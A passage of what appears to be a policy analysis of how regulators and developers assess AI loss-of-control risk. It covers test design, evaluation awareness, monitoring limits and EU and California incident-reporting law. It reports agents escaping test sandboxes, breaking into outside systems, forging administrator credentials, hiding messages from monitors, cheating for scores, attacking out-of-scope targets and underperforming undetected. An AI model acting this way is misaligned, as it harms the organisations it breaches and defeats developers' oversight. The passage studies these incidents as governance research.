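Any change would need a new law, and one passed in the 2027 session would normally take effect in January 2028, a year after the recommendation. If the compute needed for a given capability kept halving every eight months, training a model as capable as one that took 10^26 FLOP at the time of the recommendation would by then take about 3.5×10^25 FLOP.

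## Can an assessment detect a disposition to escape control?

Once a compute threshold has selected a model, an assessor can call its loss-of-control risk acceptable on three grounds: the model could not escape control if it tried, it could but isn't inclined to, or safeguards would stop it. Developers usually combine these arguments, but each needs its own evidence:

| Argument | Evidence it needs | What would undermine it |
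|---|---|---|
| Inability | The model fails at tasks an escape would require, even when skilled testers push it to succeed | A more capable successor, weak testing or deliberate underperformance |
| Disposition | The model behaves well in situations that resemble its real use | Bad behaviour too rare to show up, unrealistic tests or a model that recognises tests |
| Safeguards | Monitoring and restrictions stop deliberate attempts by a model at least as capable | Abilities that outgrow the safeguards, or harm that nobody can reverse in time |

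### The model is not capable enough

If a model is weak, showing that it is unable to escape control is enough to clear it, whatever its disposition. The warning levels in Google DeepMind's 2025 Framework can support this argument. While a model is clearly below them, the company can discount disasters that depend on the model outwitting its overseers.

The argument weakens as models improve because escaping would require skills that developers are trying to build, such as coding, planning and working alone for long periods. In its pilot report on sabotage risk, Anthropic (2025) relied partly on its models being unreliable at long tasks and poor at deception. By February 2026, Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 used limited reliability to support a narrower claim, that the model could not undermine the company's tests of its alignment (how well its behaviour matches what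 its developer intends).

The August 2026 risk report relies on an even narrower claim, that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", the ability to misbehave without leaving signs that the company's oversight would pick up. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, points out that Anthropic accepts that many of its other claims would fail if this one did. Much of the evidence is that the models did badly in tests of concealment, but a model that was good at concealment might do badly on purpose. Mowshowitz still thinks the claim is probably true for now.

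Capability tests can also become too easy. Axios reported that Anthropic wrote it was less confident in its assessment of its unreleased Model 2 because its most concrete tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities". If a model completes all 40 of Larkfield's self-copying tasks, the test can't distinguish it from a far more capable successor.

Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" and attributed the change to greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. It had designed those evaluations to test the models' capabilities rather than their dispositions.

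### The model is capable but not so disposed

OpenAI could not rely on inability when it released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) rates the model's hacking ability as "Critical", meaning that with the right tools it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The company's case for release therefore depended heavily on Astra's disposition. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares the model with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol:

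| What the model did in the test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Tried to get around a safety reviewer's refusal | 5% of runs | 0% |
| Looked for a way past a warning or access barrier | 64% | 19% |
| Attacked an off-limits system during a very hard hacking task | 55.4% | 0% |
| Followed improper instructions on a message board for agents | 52% | 0% |
| Caused an unintended outcome in simulated office work | 18.8% | 3.4% |
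| Falsified data in a simulated research task (Apollo Research's test) | 36 of 100 runs | 17 of 10,000 |

The improvement is large and appears in many different tests. OpenAI built the tests of the safety reviewer and the access barriers after Astra's training finished, so Astra could not have learned the answers to them. But OpenAI ran them without the safeguards that ordinary users' sessions have and made several of them deliberately difficult, so the percentages don't measure how often Astra misbehaves in normal use.

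Six days after release, OpenAI added a warning to the system card that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings. In tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, Astra's rate of serious overreach varied with the situation. The institute gave Astra hard cybersecurity tasks in a simulation where internet access seemed to be on by accident. Astra attacked targets outside the task in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 (0.4%) when they more explicitly ruled it out. The institute also found no case of Astra sabotaging AI safety research.

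An assessment can prove that a model has a bad disposition by finding a single failure, but it can't prove that the model lacks one, however many tests the model passes. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues used simulations to document four kinds of failure in frontier models, including covertly changing code and mislabelling transcripts to influence what happened later. Their case studies show that such models can do these things, but aren't designed to measure how often they do them in ordinary work.

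Good behaviour also has to improve faster than capability to keep the risk constant. According to *Section 4a*, a summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic described the model as its best-aligned "by a significant margin" but also as probably its greatest alignment-related risk so far. Both can be true. If a new model misbehaves half as often, but people give it three times as much work and each failure does twice as much damage, the expected harm triples.

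### Safeguards would stop it

For the safeguards argument, testers assume the model will try to cause harm, or instruct it to try, and measure how often the safeguards stop it. The argument then depends on a monitor seeing the attempt, recognising it and alerting somebody who can act before the damage is done.

Suppose Kestrel needs ten separate actions to cause serious harm, and Larkfield's monitor has a 30% chance of catching each one. The chance of catching at least one is 1 − 0.7^10, or about 97%. Anthropic similarly argues that a model would probably need many attempts and that Anthropic's monitoring would catch at least one. The 97% figure assumes the monitor's failures are independent. If a shared blind spot means the monitor catches either all ten actions or none, the chance is only 30%. It is also 30% if a single action is enough to do irreversible damage. Mowshowitz doubts the argument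 partly because a dangerous attempt might look much like the minor misbehaviour that companies already tolerate.

Monitoring also loses information. Mowshowitz reports that a second filter in Anthropic's system cut false alarms by a factor of about 185, but in two cases also discarded most of the real alarms. Evidence about a whole system is harder to get than evidence about its parts. Anthropic corrected its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) on Mythos Preview three days after publishing it, to make clear that red-teamers had tested only one key component of the monitoring system.

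OpenAI monitors everything Astra does with tools, including the reasoning it writes before acting. Transformer quotes OpenAI researcher Tomek Korbak as saying that this kind of monitoring "has no good substitute now". But Astra's reasoning reveals less about misbehaviour than earlier models' reasoning did, and when OpenAI instructed Astra to evade its monitors, Astra sometimes succeeded. Astra could also deliberately underperform in tests without being detected, which also weakens the inability argument.

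OpenAI released Astra anyway, mainly because its tests showed that the model was more likely to respect restrictions. The case for release therefore relies on Astra's disposition to make up for weaker safeguards. But the evidence about disposition is not fully independent of those safeguards, because OpenAI based it partly on Astra's written reasoning. In one exercise, OpenAI had both models redo 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff, and an automated monitor flagged severe misbehaviour 73 times for Sol and 34 times for Astra. If the monitor caught 90% of Sol's severe cases but only 42% of Astra's, the two models would have behaved equally badly. Such a large drop in detection seems unlikely, especially as Astra also did better in tests that looked only at actions, but weaker detection could explain some of the improvement.

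### When a model recognises a test

A disposition test is useful only if the model behaves in it as it would in use. Developers measure evaluation awareness mostly by counting how often a model mentions in its written reasoning that it may be in a test:

- Claude Mythos Preview privately considered this possibility in about 29% of transcripts from Anthropic's main behavioural tests, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*. The rate rose in scenarios about resisting shutdown and working with a lot of autonomy.
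- In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned evaluation significantly more than earlier models.
- In OpenAI's replayed coding tasks, Astra's reasoning showed awareness 9.6% of the time and Sol's 2.8%.
- In Apollo Research's tests, Astra mentioned evaluation in 41.1% of samples at a high reasoning setting, compared with 27.7% for the older GPT-5.5. At the maximum setting, Astra's rate was 50.6%.

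A model can also recognise a test without writing that it has, so the true rates of recognition may be higher. Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against its alignment, given this awareness and the fact that Apollo had only three days with the model. Under the EU Code, 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations.

Recognising a test doesn't necessarily change what a model does. When OpenAI excluded the coding tasks in which either model had shown awareness of being tested, Astra still had about 57% fewer severe flags than Sol, compared with 53% fewer across all tasks. Stated awareness therefore doesn't explain Astra's improvement on these tasks. In the UK institute's test, awareness might have made Astra look worse, if it attacked outside targets only because it correctly thought they were simulated. But the institute notes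 that other developers' models have wrongly called parts of a real environment simulated before acting out of bounds.

An experiment by Anthropic shows that a model's awareness of being tested can greatly affect its behaviour. The company trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 to seek high scores by any means, including cheating. Mowshowitz recounts that the model cheated significantly less on impossible coding tasks when the instructions described them as a test for cheating, and that it often reasoned that not cheating was the desired behaviour. The same change in wording barely affected the model as it was before this training. A model with a bad disposition may therefore respond more to an obvious test than a well-behaved one does.

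How much evidence is lost when a model recognises tests depends on which tests it recognises. If Kestrel behaves well in 10,000 runs but recognises a random half of them as tests, Larkfield can treat the result as 5,000 clean runs. But if Kestrel recognises almost every run that offers a chance to resist shutdown, and few of the others, Larkfield may have hardly any evidence about the behaviour it most needs to know about. The figures for Mythos Preview suggest that the second pattern is the more realistic concern.

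More realistic tests help. OpenAI built its coding exercise from real tasks, and a model asked to tell the real version from Astra's simulated one mistook the simulation for the real version 42.6% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. But ordinary coding tasks seldom include a good opportunity to escape control, and adding one may make the task look like a test again.

### How much a clean test proves

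Even without evaluation awareness, tests can easily miss rare behaviour. If a model misbehaves with probability p in each run, the chance of seeing nothing in n independent runs is:

(1 − p)^n

The highest rate that a clean test leaves plausible at 95% confidence is the value of p that makes this equal to 0.05. For large n, it is close to 3/n. If Kestrel commits no bad act in 10,000 runs, its true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000. At that rate, ten million uses would produce about 3,000 bad acts. Most would probably be minor or be stopped by safeguards, but if one in 1,000 got through and did serious damage, there would be three disasters.

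By the same formula, a small test can easily miss a real problem. A review of 141,006 of Anthropic's test runs found three incidents in which models had hacked real websites. At that rate, a test of 1,000 runs would find no incidents about 98% of the time. A test would need about 141,000 runs to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. Three incidents are too few to estimate the rate precisely, but even at the top of the plausible range, about 6 in 100,000, a test of 1,000 runs would find none 94% of the time.

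Apollo's result for Astra shows the value of a large sample. Apollo found falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs. If it had run Astra only 100 times, as it did Sol, it would have had an 84% chance of finding none. In another 20,000 runs, the instructions explained the harm that false data would do, and Astra never falsified data. With such an explanation in the instructions, the true rate could still be as high as 1.5 in 10,000, and this limit doesn't apply to runs without one.

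OpenAI's exercise produced no flags at its highest severity level, which covers behaviour that is part of a broader misaligned plan. Because the exercise included 54,218 tasks, the true rate could still be as high as about 5.5 in 100,000, or 550 cases in ten million tasks.

All these limits assume that the runs are a fair sample of real use, which repeating a few scenarios many times doesn't provide. Suppose Larkfield tests 20 independent scenarios 500 times each and sees no bad behaviour in any of the 10,000 runs. The formula should then use the number of scenarios, 20, which gives an upper limit of 14%. About one in seven of the situations in which Kestrel is used could still bring out the behaviour.

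Barrett and colleagues note that some researchers think conventional probabilistic methods can't be applied to loss of control in complex systems that include AI. That is a good reason to distrust a precise estimate of the risk. The calculation here shows only that a clean result leaves a lot unproved, even under favourable assumptions.

Real use eventually provides a much larger sample than any test. METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low but not negligible, although it found several of the supporting claims weak. METR was confident partly because the public had already been using the model for weeks without a major incident. An assessor who has to decide before release doesn't have this evidence.

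### Looking inside the model and planting faults

Interpretability research examines the numbers a model computes internally, so it can provide evidence that doesn't depend on what the model writes or does. Anthropic's analysis of Claude Mythos 5, for example, indicated that the model recognised some of its reckless or destructive actions as transgressive while carrying them out. A tester who saw only the actions could have taken them for honest mistakes. Mowshowitz, who is sceptical of much of Anthropic's test evidence, finds some reassurance in what the company learned by examining its models' internals.

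Outside evaluators often lack the access this work requires. Apollo could not even read Sol's written reasoning, so it compared Astra's evaluation awareness with that of an older model. The EU Code says that evaluators should get access to a model's internal activity "as appropriate", which leaves open when they should get it.

Finding a sign of bad intent inside a model is informative, but finding none proves little unless the assessor knows how often the method misses such signs. Researchers can estimate this by training a model to have a fault and asking auditors to find it. Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic Alignment Science Blog* lists a January 2026 study of this kind, in which Anthropic tested its pre-release audits on models trained to sabotage the company overtly. According to the study's title, the audits can catch such models.

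Suppose Larkfield thinks there is a 10% chance that Kestrel has a dangerous disposition, and its auditors catch 80% of planted faults and never raise a false alarm. If they find nothing in Kestrel, the chance falls to about 2%:

(0.10 × 0.20) / (0.10 × 0.20 + 0.90) ≈ 0.022

If naturally arising faults are harder to find and the auditors catch only 30% of them, the chance falls to about 7%. The catch rate is also uncertain, because auditors who found all 20 planted faults could still have a true miss rate of up to 14%.

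Much therefore depends on whether planted faults are a fair guide to natural ones. Anthropic argued in its February 2026 risk report that researchers find it difficult to produce coherently or subtly misaligned models even when they try, so ordinary training is unlikely to produce one by accident. This argument is reasonable, but it also means that auditors have mostly practised on models with obvious faults. The version of Opus 4.8 trained to seek high scores still looked fairly well aligned in situations with no score or grader, so an audit that used only such situations might have passed it.

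### Can a capability tier register a change in disposition?

The EU Code lets companies define their loss-of-control tiers by capability alone. Under such a definition, a change in a model's disposition doesn't change its tier unless it also affects the model's test scores. A small fine-tuning run like those in *Emergent Misalignment* could therefore make Heron hostile to oversight without changing its tier.

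A company could include disposition in its tiers and define it measurably, as the Code requires. Larkfield might put a model in a higher tier if a monitor flagged severe misbehaviour in more than 0.1% of realistic tasks. In OpenAI's exercise, the rate was 0.135% for Sol and 0.063% for Astra, which would put them on opposite sides of that limit. Each model was tested on more than 54,000 tasks, so chance alone is unlikely to explain this. The uncertainty comes from how well the monitor works and whether the models behaved naturally.

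A sensible rule would therefore use disposition to move a model up a tier but never down, because good behaviour could have several explanations. A company that defined its own limit would still have a reason to choose a lenient monitor, so the AI Office would need to check how well the monitor detects planted misbehaviour.

There are good reasons for the Code's approach. Tiers need reasonably stable measurements, which capability tests can provide more easily than disposition tests. If tiers depended on disposition, a company might also use a few test runs in which its model behaved well to justify weaker safeguards. The final decision on a risk still takes disposition into account and must include a safety margin for uncertainty. The Code also requires a company to review its Framework if it has reason to believe that a change in its models' capabilities or propensities has materially undermined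 the Framework.

This defence works well for models that clearly can't escape control. For a more capable model, a margin on the capability score doesn't help with doubts about disposition. Larkfield's margin of five self-copying tasks allows for Heron being slightly more able than it seemed, but not for it having behaved well because it recognised the test. The Code's wording is broad enough to require a margin for that too. Larkfield could, for example, count only the runs in which Heron showed no awareness of being tested, assume the highest rate of misbehaviour that those runs leave plausible, and decide whether its safeguards would be adequate at that rate.

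Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), which summarises the study by Stix and colleagues, argues that governance based mainly on capabilities is too immature to rely on. It recommends limiting where a model is used, what tools it has and what it may do with them. These limits become harder to maintain as companies want their models to do more.

### Can light benchmarks show that a model is "similarly safe"?

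The Code's lighter route lets a company skip outside evaluation based partly on light benchmarks. These can compare capabilities reasonably well, but they are far too small to compare rare behaviour. If Larkfield ran 500 realistic coding tasks on two models with the same rates as Sol and Astra, it would expect 0.7 severe flags from one and 0.3 from the other. It would most likely see none or one from each and be unable to tell which model was better. It would need roughly 30,000 tasks per model for an 80% chance of detecting this twofold difference.

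The requirement to consider known differences covers this gap only if the company looks for them. The Code does add that the comparison needs a safety margin wide enough to allow for missing information and measurement errors. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for companies following the Code, calls for a full reassessment when a model's capabilities or propensities change materially. It notes that light tests may reveal a change in capabilities, and it provides for monitoring both capabilities and propensities after release. Monitoring could reveal a change in disposition, but only after the company had decided whether to skip outside evaluation.

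Whether the lighter route is justified should depend on why the reference model, Heron, was acceptable. If Heron passed because it couldn't escape control, a successor with the same access and no greater capabilities probably can't either. If Heron passed because safeguards stopped it in tests that assumed the worst about its disposition, those safeguards will probably also stop a successor that is no better at evading them. In both cases, comparing the two models' capabilities provides most of the evidence needed to assess the successor.

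If Heron passed because it behaved well, however, its benchmark scores are no evidence that a successor will behave well too. Larkfield would have to repeat the disposition tests with equally large samples. The Code doesn't make this distinction, but Larkfield has to explain in Heron's Model Report why the model's risks were acceptable. The AI Office could therefore check which argument Larkfield had relied on before accepting that the successor was "similarly safe".

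## Does the duty to assess begin early enough?

During 2026, AI models broke into the systems of outside organisations while their developers were still testing them. A prototype that OpenAI never meant to release was responsible for most of the worst breach. An assessment finished just before release would have come too late for some of these incidents, and the prototype might never have had one. The compute thresholds didn't cause this timing problem, since a developer can tell before training ends whether its model will cross them.

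### Models that got out during tests

In July, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of the prototype and of GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, with some safeguards switched off. The models were supposed to have no internet access, but *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that they got online, searched for answers to the test, and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. Between 11 and 13 July, according to OpenAI's technical report, they ran code on 41 of the platform's production server workers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also took over an application belonging to a customer of the cloud company Modal and used someone's account on another service to store files.

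OpenAI had several warnings. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet against the rules. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to a test in which agents were using the message board and probing the network, but the staff on call advised that the test could continue. On 5 July, OpenAI discovered that somebody had gained administrator control of an internal server. It closed the security holes it knew about and resumed the tests on 7 July. By the next day, the agents had used another flaw to get back online and had rebuilt their message board.

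Hugging Face announced on 16 July that somebody had attacked it. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer, to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI didn't connect the attack with its own models until 20 July, and it told the public on 21 July.

OpenAI attributes the behaviour to cheating for a better score, persistence on tasks that seemed impossible, unauthorised communication, and agents adopting one another's goals. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that none of OpenAI's models had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among these 198. OpenAI's staff had mostly treated the early signs as server faults, whereas an assessor looking for a bad disposition would have wanted to know why the agents kept trying to get out.

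OpenAI's agents had also caused trouble at RubyGems, a public registry of software packages. According to The Brussels Times' *OpenAI confirms autonomous AI breaches* (2026), the registry stopped accepting new accounts for four days from 12 May and deleted over 500 malicious files. OpenAI said the agents had only sought internet access for harmless tasks and public information. Independent security researchers, not OpenAI, disclosed the episode in September. They said the agents had tried to exploit a security flaw, but OpenAI said it could not confirm this.

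*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs after the Hugging Face news and found six, across three incidents, in which Claude had entered a real organisation's systems. The earliest dated from April. Claude Opus 4.7 reached a database holding several hundred rows of a company's live data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems in about an hour. An unreleased research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application.

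Anthropic blames a misunderstanding with Irregular, the firm that ran the test environment. Claude was told that it had no internet access, but the machines were online. Anthropic therefore sees the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to misalignment. That is fair for most of what happened, but Opus 4.7 continued its attack after recognising that the target was real. The research model stopped once it recognised this.

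Google followed on 18 September. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that a Gemini model had entered three companies' systems during a cybersecurity test, partly by guessing credentials that it treated as within the test's scope.

### Light tests first, full assessment later

Under the EU's Code of Practice, a provider can leave its full assessment until shortly before release. Until then, it must run lighter tests at points it chooses, such as when the model reaches a certain amount of training compute, enters a new stage of development or gets access to new tools. These tests can be automated and don't have to meet the Code's standards for full evaluations.

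Suppose Larkfield finishes pre-training Heron in May, starts testing its hacking ability in June and plans to release it in September. If Heron escapes on 20 June, Larkfield may have run only an automated test in May and still have kept to the Code's timetable, because the full assessment might not be due until ten weeks later.

A full assessment at every stage is impractical because most evaluations need about four weeks under the Code, and Heron's pre-training takes only 53 days. Larkfield could test one version while training the next, but the model would already have changed by the time each result arrived.

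Lighter tests could still have been useful in OpenAI's case. When the company reviewed its training records, it found that the prototype's predecessors had increasingly searched for hidden files and probed the limits of their tools during a training run. Training had then reinforced this behaviour. OpenAI had used what it learned from the incident to tune the monitor for this review, so an ordinary monitor might have missed some of these cases in June. But a team had noticed the message board in May without that monitor.

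Starting tests earlier is also risky, because these models escaped during the kind of test that an assessment needs. Developers switch off safeguards in such tests to measure a model's full capabilities. A law that required more of this testing, without requiring anyone to check the test environment first, could lead to more escapes.

### Does the AI Act apply before release?

The European Commission told Soares that providers must assess and reduce a model's systemic risks "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". Others doubt that the AI Act applies that early. Gianmarco Gori, a law researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, calls the Act "product legislation", built around the moment a product goes on the market. He thinks experts haven't settled how far the AI Office can use its powers on a model that a developer is still testing.

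Article 2(8) is the main obstacle for the Commission. It excludes from the Act "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before it goes on the market. *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, by the think tank cep, argues that this exclusion covers the Hugging Face case because the model was unreleased and the test was internal. Other parts of the Act support that reading. Article 2(1) applies the rules to providers that place general-purpose models on the EU market, and the Act's definition of these models leaves out any used only for research, development or prototyping before release.

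The Commission has good textual arguments too. Article 55 requires providers to assess risks that may stem from a model's development, as well as from its sale and use. Their duty under Article 52 to notify the Commission can arise before training starts. It would be odd to require such early notice if nothing else applied until release.

Both sides can cite Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory introduction. According to the recital, providers' duties apply once a model is on the market, but models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations". Courts can use a recital to interpret an article but not to override it, so "always" doesn't remove the exemption in Article 2(8).

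These provisions fit together best if the duties apply once a provider releases the model, and then also cover its earlier development. Once Heron is on sale, the Commission could penalise Larkfield for ignoring risks in June, but it is much less clear that it could have intervened at the time. If Larkfield never releases Heron, the exemption has no obvious end, as was the case with OpenAI's prototype.

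This result could change depending on what counts as one model. The Commission treats everything that a developer builds from one large pre-training run as the same model. On 19 July, according to OpenAI, a different internal model used material that earlier agents had left behind and regained control of part of the company's infrastructure. It belonged to the same family as GPT-6 Astra but had different post-training. If the two shared a pre-training run, the Commission could argue that the July model was an early version of a model that OpenAI released in September.

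The exemption is weakest for models already on sale. GPT-5.6 Sol's agents reproduced one of the attacks on Hugging Face and copied private test data into a public dataset. If OpenAI was selling Sol in the EU by then, this was not testing before release. The same goes for Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5, depending on when they were tested and released. The Commission may therefore find it easier to bring a case about Sol than about the prototype, even though Sol did less damage.

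### Real-world testing and internal use

The exemption in Article 2(8) does not cover testing in real-world conditions. MLex (2026) notes that it is unclear how this limit applies when a model escapes from a supposedly closed environment.

The Act defines real-world testing as a temporary trial of an AI system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation, to gather data. That describes a planned trial, such as a few hospitals trying out a diagnostic tool. OpenAI planned a closed test, which was not meant to include an attack on Hugging Face. The definition also refers to AI systems rather than models.

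A regulator could reply that a test takes place in real-world conditions if it reaches the real world, whatever the developer intended. This argument fits Anthropic's incidents better than OpenAI's, because Anthropic's test machines were open to the internet and no breakout was needed. But the definition supports the opposite reading in both cases. Even if the argument succeeded, it would only remove the exemption, and the Commission would still have to show that the company was the provider of a model on the EU market.

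A model can also have serious effects when a company uses it for its own work. Recital 97 would free a provider from its duties for a model used in purely internal processes, if those processes are not essential for providing a product or service to others and the use doesn't affect people's rights. Suppose Larkfield's engineers start using Heron in June to run the security of a service that Larkfield sells. That use looks essential to the service, so Larkfield couldn't rely on the recital. Larkfield could probably rely on it if Heron only summarised staff meetings.

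Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies not to assume that a model they keep in-house is outside the Act. The warning matters most for a model like Heron, which does a company's daily work. It matters less for OpenAI's prototype, which a few staff used for research. Even so, the Hugging Face users whose credentials the agents took could argue that the research use affected their rights.

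The texts therefore support the Commission's position on models that are on sale and the companies' position on prototypes that nobody uses outside research. They don't address a prototype that gets out by accident. Some lawmakers and legal experts have asked whether the EU should amend the Act, which would be cleaner than stretching the meaning of "real-world conditions".

### The Commission's inquiries

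The Commission heard about the incidents before it could penalise anyone for them. *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies* reports that an official said on 31 July that both companies had informed the Commission before going public. The Commission's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August.

In August, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to providers of the most advanced models. The requests went beyond the summer's incidents to cover security, independent external testing and monitoring after release. OpenAI and Anthropic also voluntarily gave the Office documents about the incidents. In *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, Constantin (2026) reported in October, citing Euronews, that the Office had judged these documents insufficient and sent both companies formal requests.

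Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reported on 6 December that formal proceedings could open that month or slip to January. The article relies on Bloomberg's report, in which people familiar with the matter said the incidents could amount to a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Officially, the Commission had only sent requests and was still assessing the replies.

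A formal case would have to deal with the research exemption and the timing of the breaches. The known breaches happened before 2 August, when the Commission gained its power to fine providers. The duties had applied for a year by then, but the companies could argue that the Commission can't fine them for earlier conduct. That argument would be much weaker for a failure that continued into the autumn, such as an overdue incident report.

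The Commission's strongest measures also work poorly for an unreleased model. It can order a company to withdraw or recall a model, but a model that was never on sale can't be recalled, and OpenAI had stopped running the prototype by 25 July. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that it is more important to work out how to prevent the next incident. Pandit suggested that regulators might restrict models' internet access until developers have fixed the safety problems.

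### Five days to report a breach

Article 55 requires providers to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and the Code sets deadlines for this. A signatory has two days to send a first report on a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, property or the environment. Each deadline is counted from when the signatory learns that its model was involved.

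If all the publicly known incidents count as serious cybersecurity breaches, the record looks like this:

| Incident | Company knew of its model's role | Five days later | What the public record shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 20 July | 25 July | OpenAI informed the Commission, apparently by 21 July |
| Anthropic's three incidents | 24 July | 29 July | Anthropic informed the Commission before publishing on 30 July |
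| RubyGems | 12 September at the latest | 17 September | No formal report by 18 September |
| German-language wiki used as a message board | Date not public | Unknown | OpenAI has filed a report, but the Commission won't give the date |

OpenAI probably met the deadline for reporting the Hugging Face incident, though an early conversation with officials isn't necessarily a formal report. Anthropic may have met its deadline or missed it by a day. A Commission spokesperson confirmed to Euractiv that OpenAI hadn't reported the RubyGems incident (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*). The same article says OpenAI hadn't reported the wiki incident either, but in The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, another Commission spokesperson confirmed that it had.

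Whether the RubyGems incident had to be reported depends on what counts as "serious". The Act's definition, which DLA Piper (2025) quotes, covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of obligations protecting fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. A four-day halt to new registrations doesn't clearly qualify. The Code's category of serious cybersecurity breaches fits better, but only if the agents did more than the harmless tasks OpenAI describes. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) argues that the Act did require a report on the Hugging Face incident but may not require one on future incidents.

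An earlier report might have mattered more. By 5 July, OpenAI had evidence that someone had taken administrator control of one of its servers, and staff had already traced related activity to its agents. If that counted as a serious cybersecurity breach, a report was due by 10 July, the day before the agents first got into Hugging Face's production systems. But the agents had mainly harmed OpenAI itself up to then, and a company could easily decide that such an event wasn't serious enough to report.

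The deadlines also depend on a company noticing what its models do, so a developer that never checks may never have anything to report. Anthropic's earliest incident was in April, but the deadlines ran from July, when it checked its records. The two affected organisations it had reached by 30 July hadn't noticed the intrusions.

### Internal-use summaries in California

SB 53 avoids the EU's argument about product law, because it can apply to a company as soon as training starts and expressly covers risks from internal use. OpenAI has published no compute figure for its prototype but describes it as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. A model of that size in 2026 very probably exceeds California's threshold.

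In California, large frontier developers must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. They must do this every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they set and explain to the office. The state can therefore learn about a model that the public will never use, while it isn't clear that the EU can require such reports.

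Three months between summaries is a long time in a case like OpenAI's. If a developer sent its summaries at the end of each quarter, one sent on 30 June could have mentioned the alert of 27 June only if the company had recognised the alert's importance within three days. The next summary would have arrived at the end of September, more than two months after the breach became public.

The summary also covers only the assessments the developer has made. For a model that stays inside the company, the Framework has to provide for a review only before "extensive" use. Few people at OpenAI used the prototype, so the company could argue that the use wasn't extensive, even though many copies were running. Arnold and Llerena (2026) warn in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that this kind of rule gives a company an incentive to do fewer risk assessments, or do them badly, if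 it has to report only what they find and the law sets no minimum for them.

### Did California require a report on Hugging Face?

SB 53 separately requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. There are four kinds:

| Reportable incident | Does the Hugging Face case qualify? |
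|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a model's parameters, or their theft or alteration, that results in death or bodily injury | No. Nobody was hurt. |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about | No. The damage was far below 50 casualties or $1 billion. |
| Loss of control that causes death or bodily injury | No. OpenAI lost control of the agents, but they injured nobody. |
| A model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to produce this behaviour, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Probably, but OpenAI could dispute it. |

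Strangely, a clear case of models escaping their developer's control doesn't meet the definition of loss of control, because the definition requires bodily injury. That requirement makes more sense for car accidents than for AI, since an escape without injuries is the kind of warning a regulator would most want.

In July, Arnold and Llerena thought the case might meet some of the conditions for the fourth kind of incident, but doubted that it met all of them. The agents might just have used every available means to solve the task, without hiding anything from OpenAI. The test was designed to measure hacking, so it probably wasn't designed to make the agents deceive OpenAI. Arnold and Llerena thought materially increased catastrophic risk would be the hardest condition to show, because the financial damage was limited and no one was injured.

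OpenAI's August technical report strengthens the case for a duty to report. Agents had forged administrator credentials and hidden their messages in folder names. One had stored its own software under the name of a trusted program. They were deceiving OpenAI's servers rather than its staff, but a developer controls its models through its servers. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and wrote that its models could find and exploit weaknesses across several computer systems. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk includes cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight.

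On these facts, SB 53 probably required OpenAI to report the incident, and the deadline was 4 August if the company discovered it on 20 July. But OpenAI could argue in good faith that it had no duty to report, since no court has interpreted the phrase "materially increased catastrophic risk". New York's RAISE Act uses the same definition and will allow only 72 hours, so from January its regulator will face the same uncertainty with less time to resolve it. Illinois has also copied the definition.

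Anthropic's incidents fall outside all four categories. Nobody was injured, and Claude didn't deceive Anthropic or get around its controls, because the machines were already online. The law therefore didn't require Anthropic to tell California that its models had broken into three real organisations.

The public can't yet see how California's duties have worked. SB 53 exempts incident reports and internal-use summaries from public-records requests. From 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual report on incidents, but only in anonymised and aggregated form. If only two or three companies have reported anything, the office may have to leave out most of the details outsiders want.

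### What could have stopped the breaches

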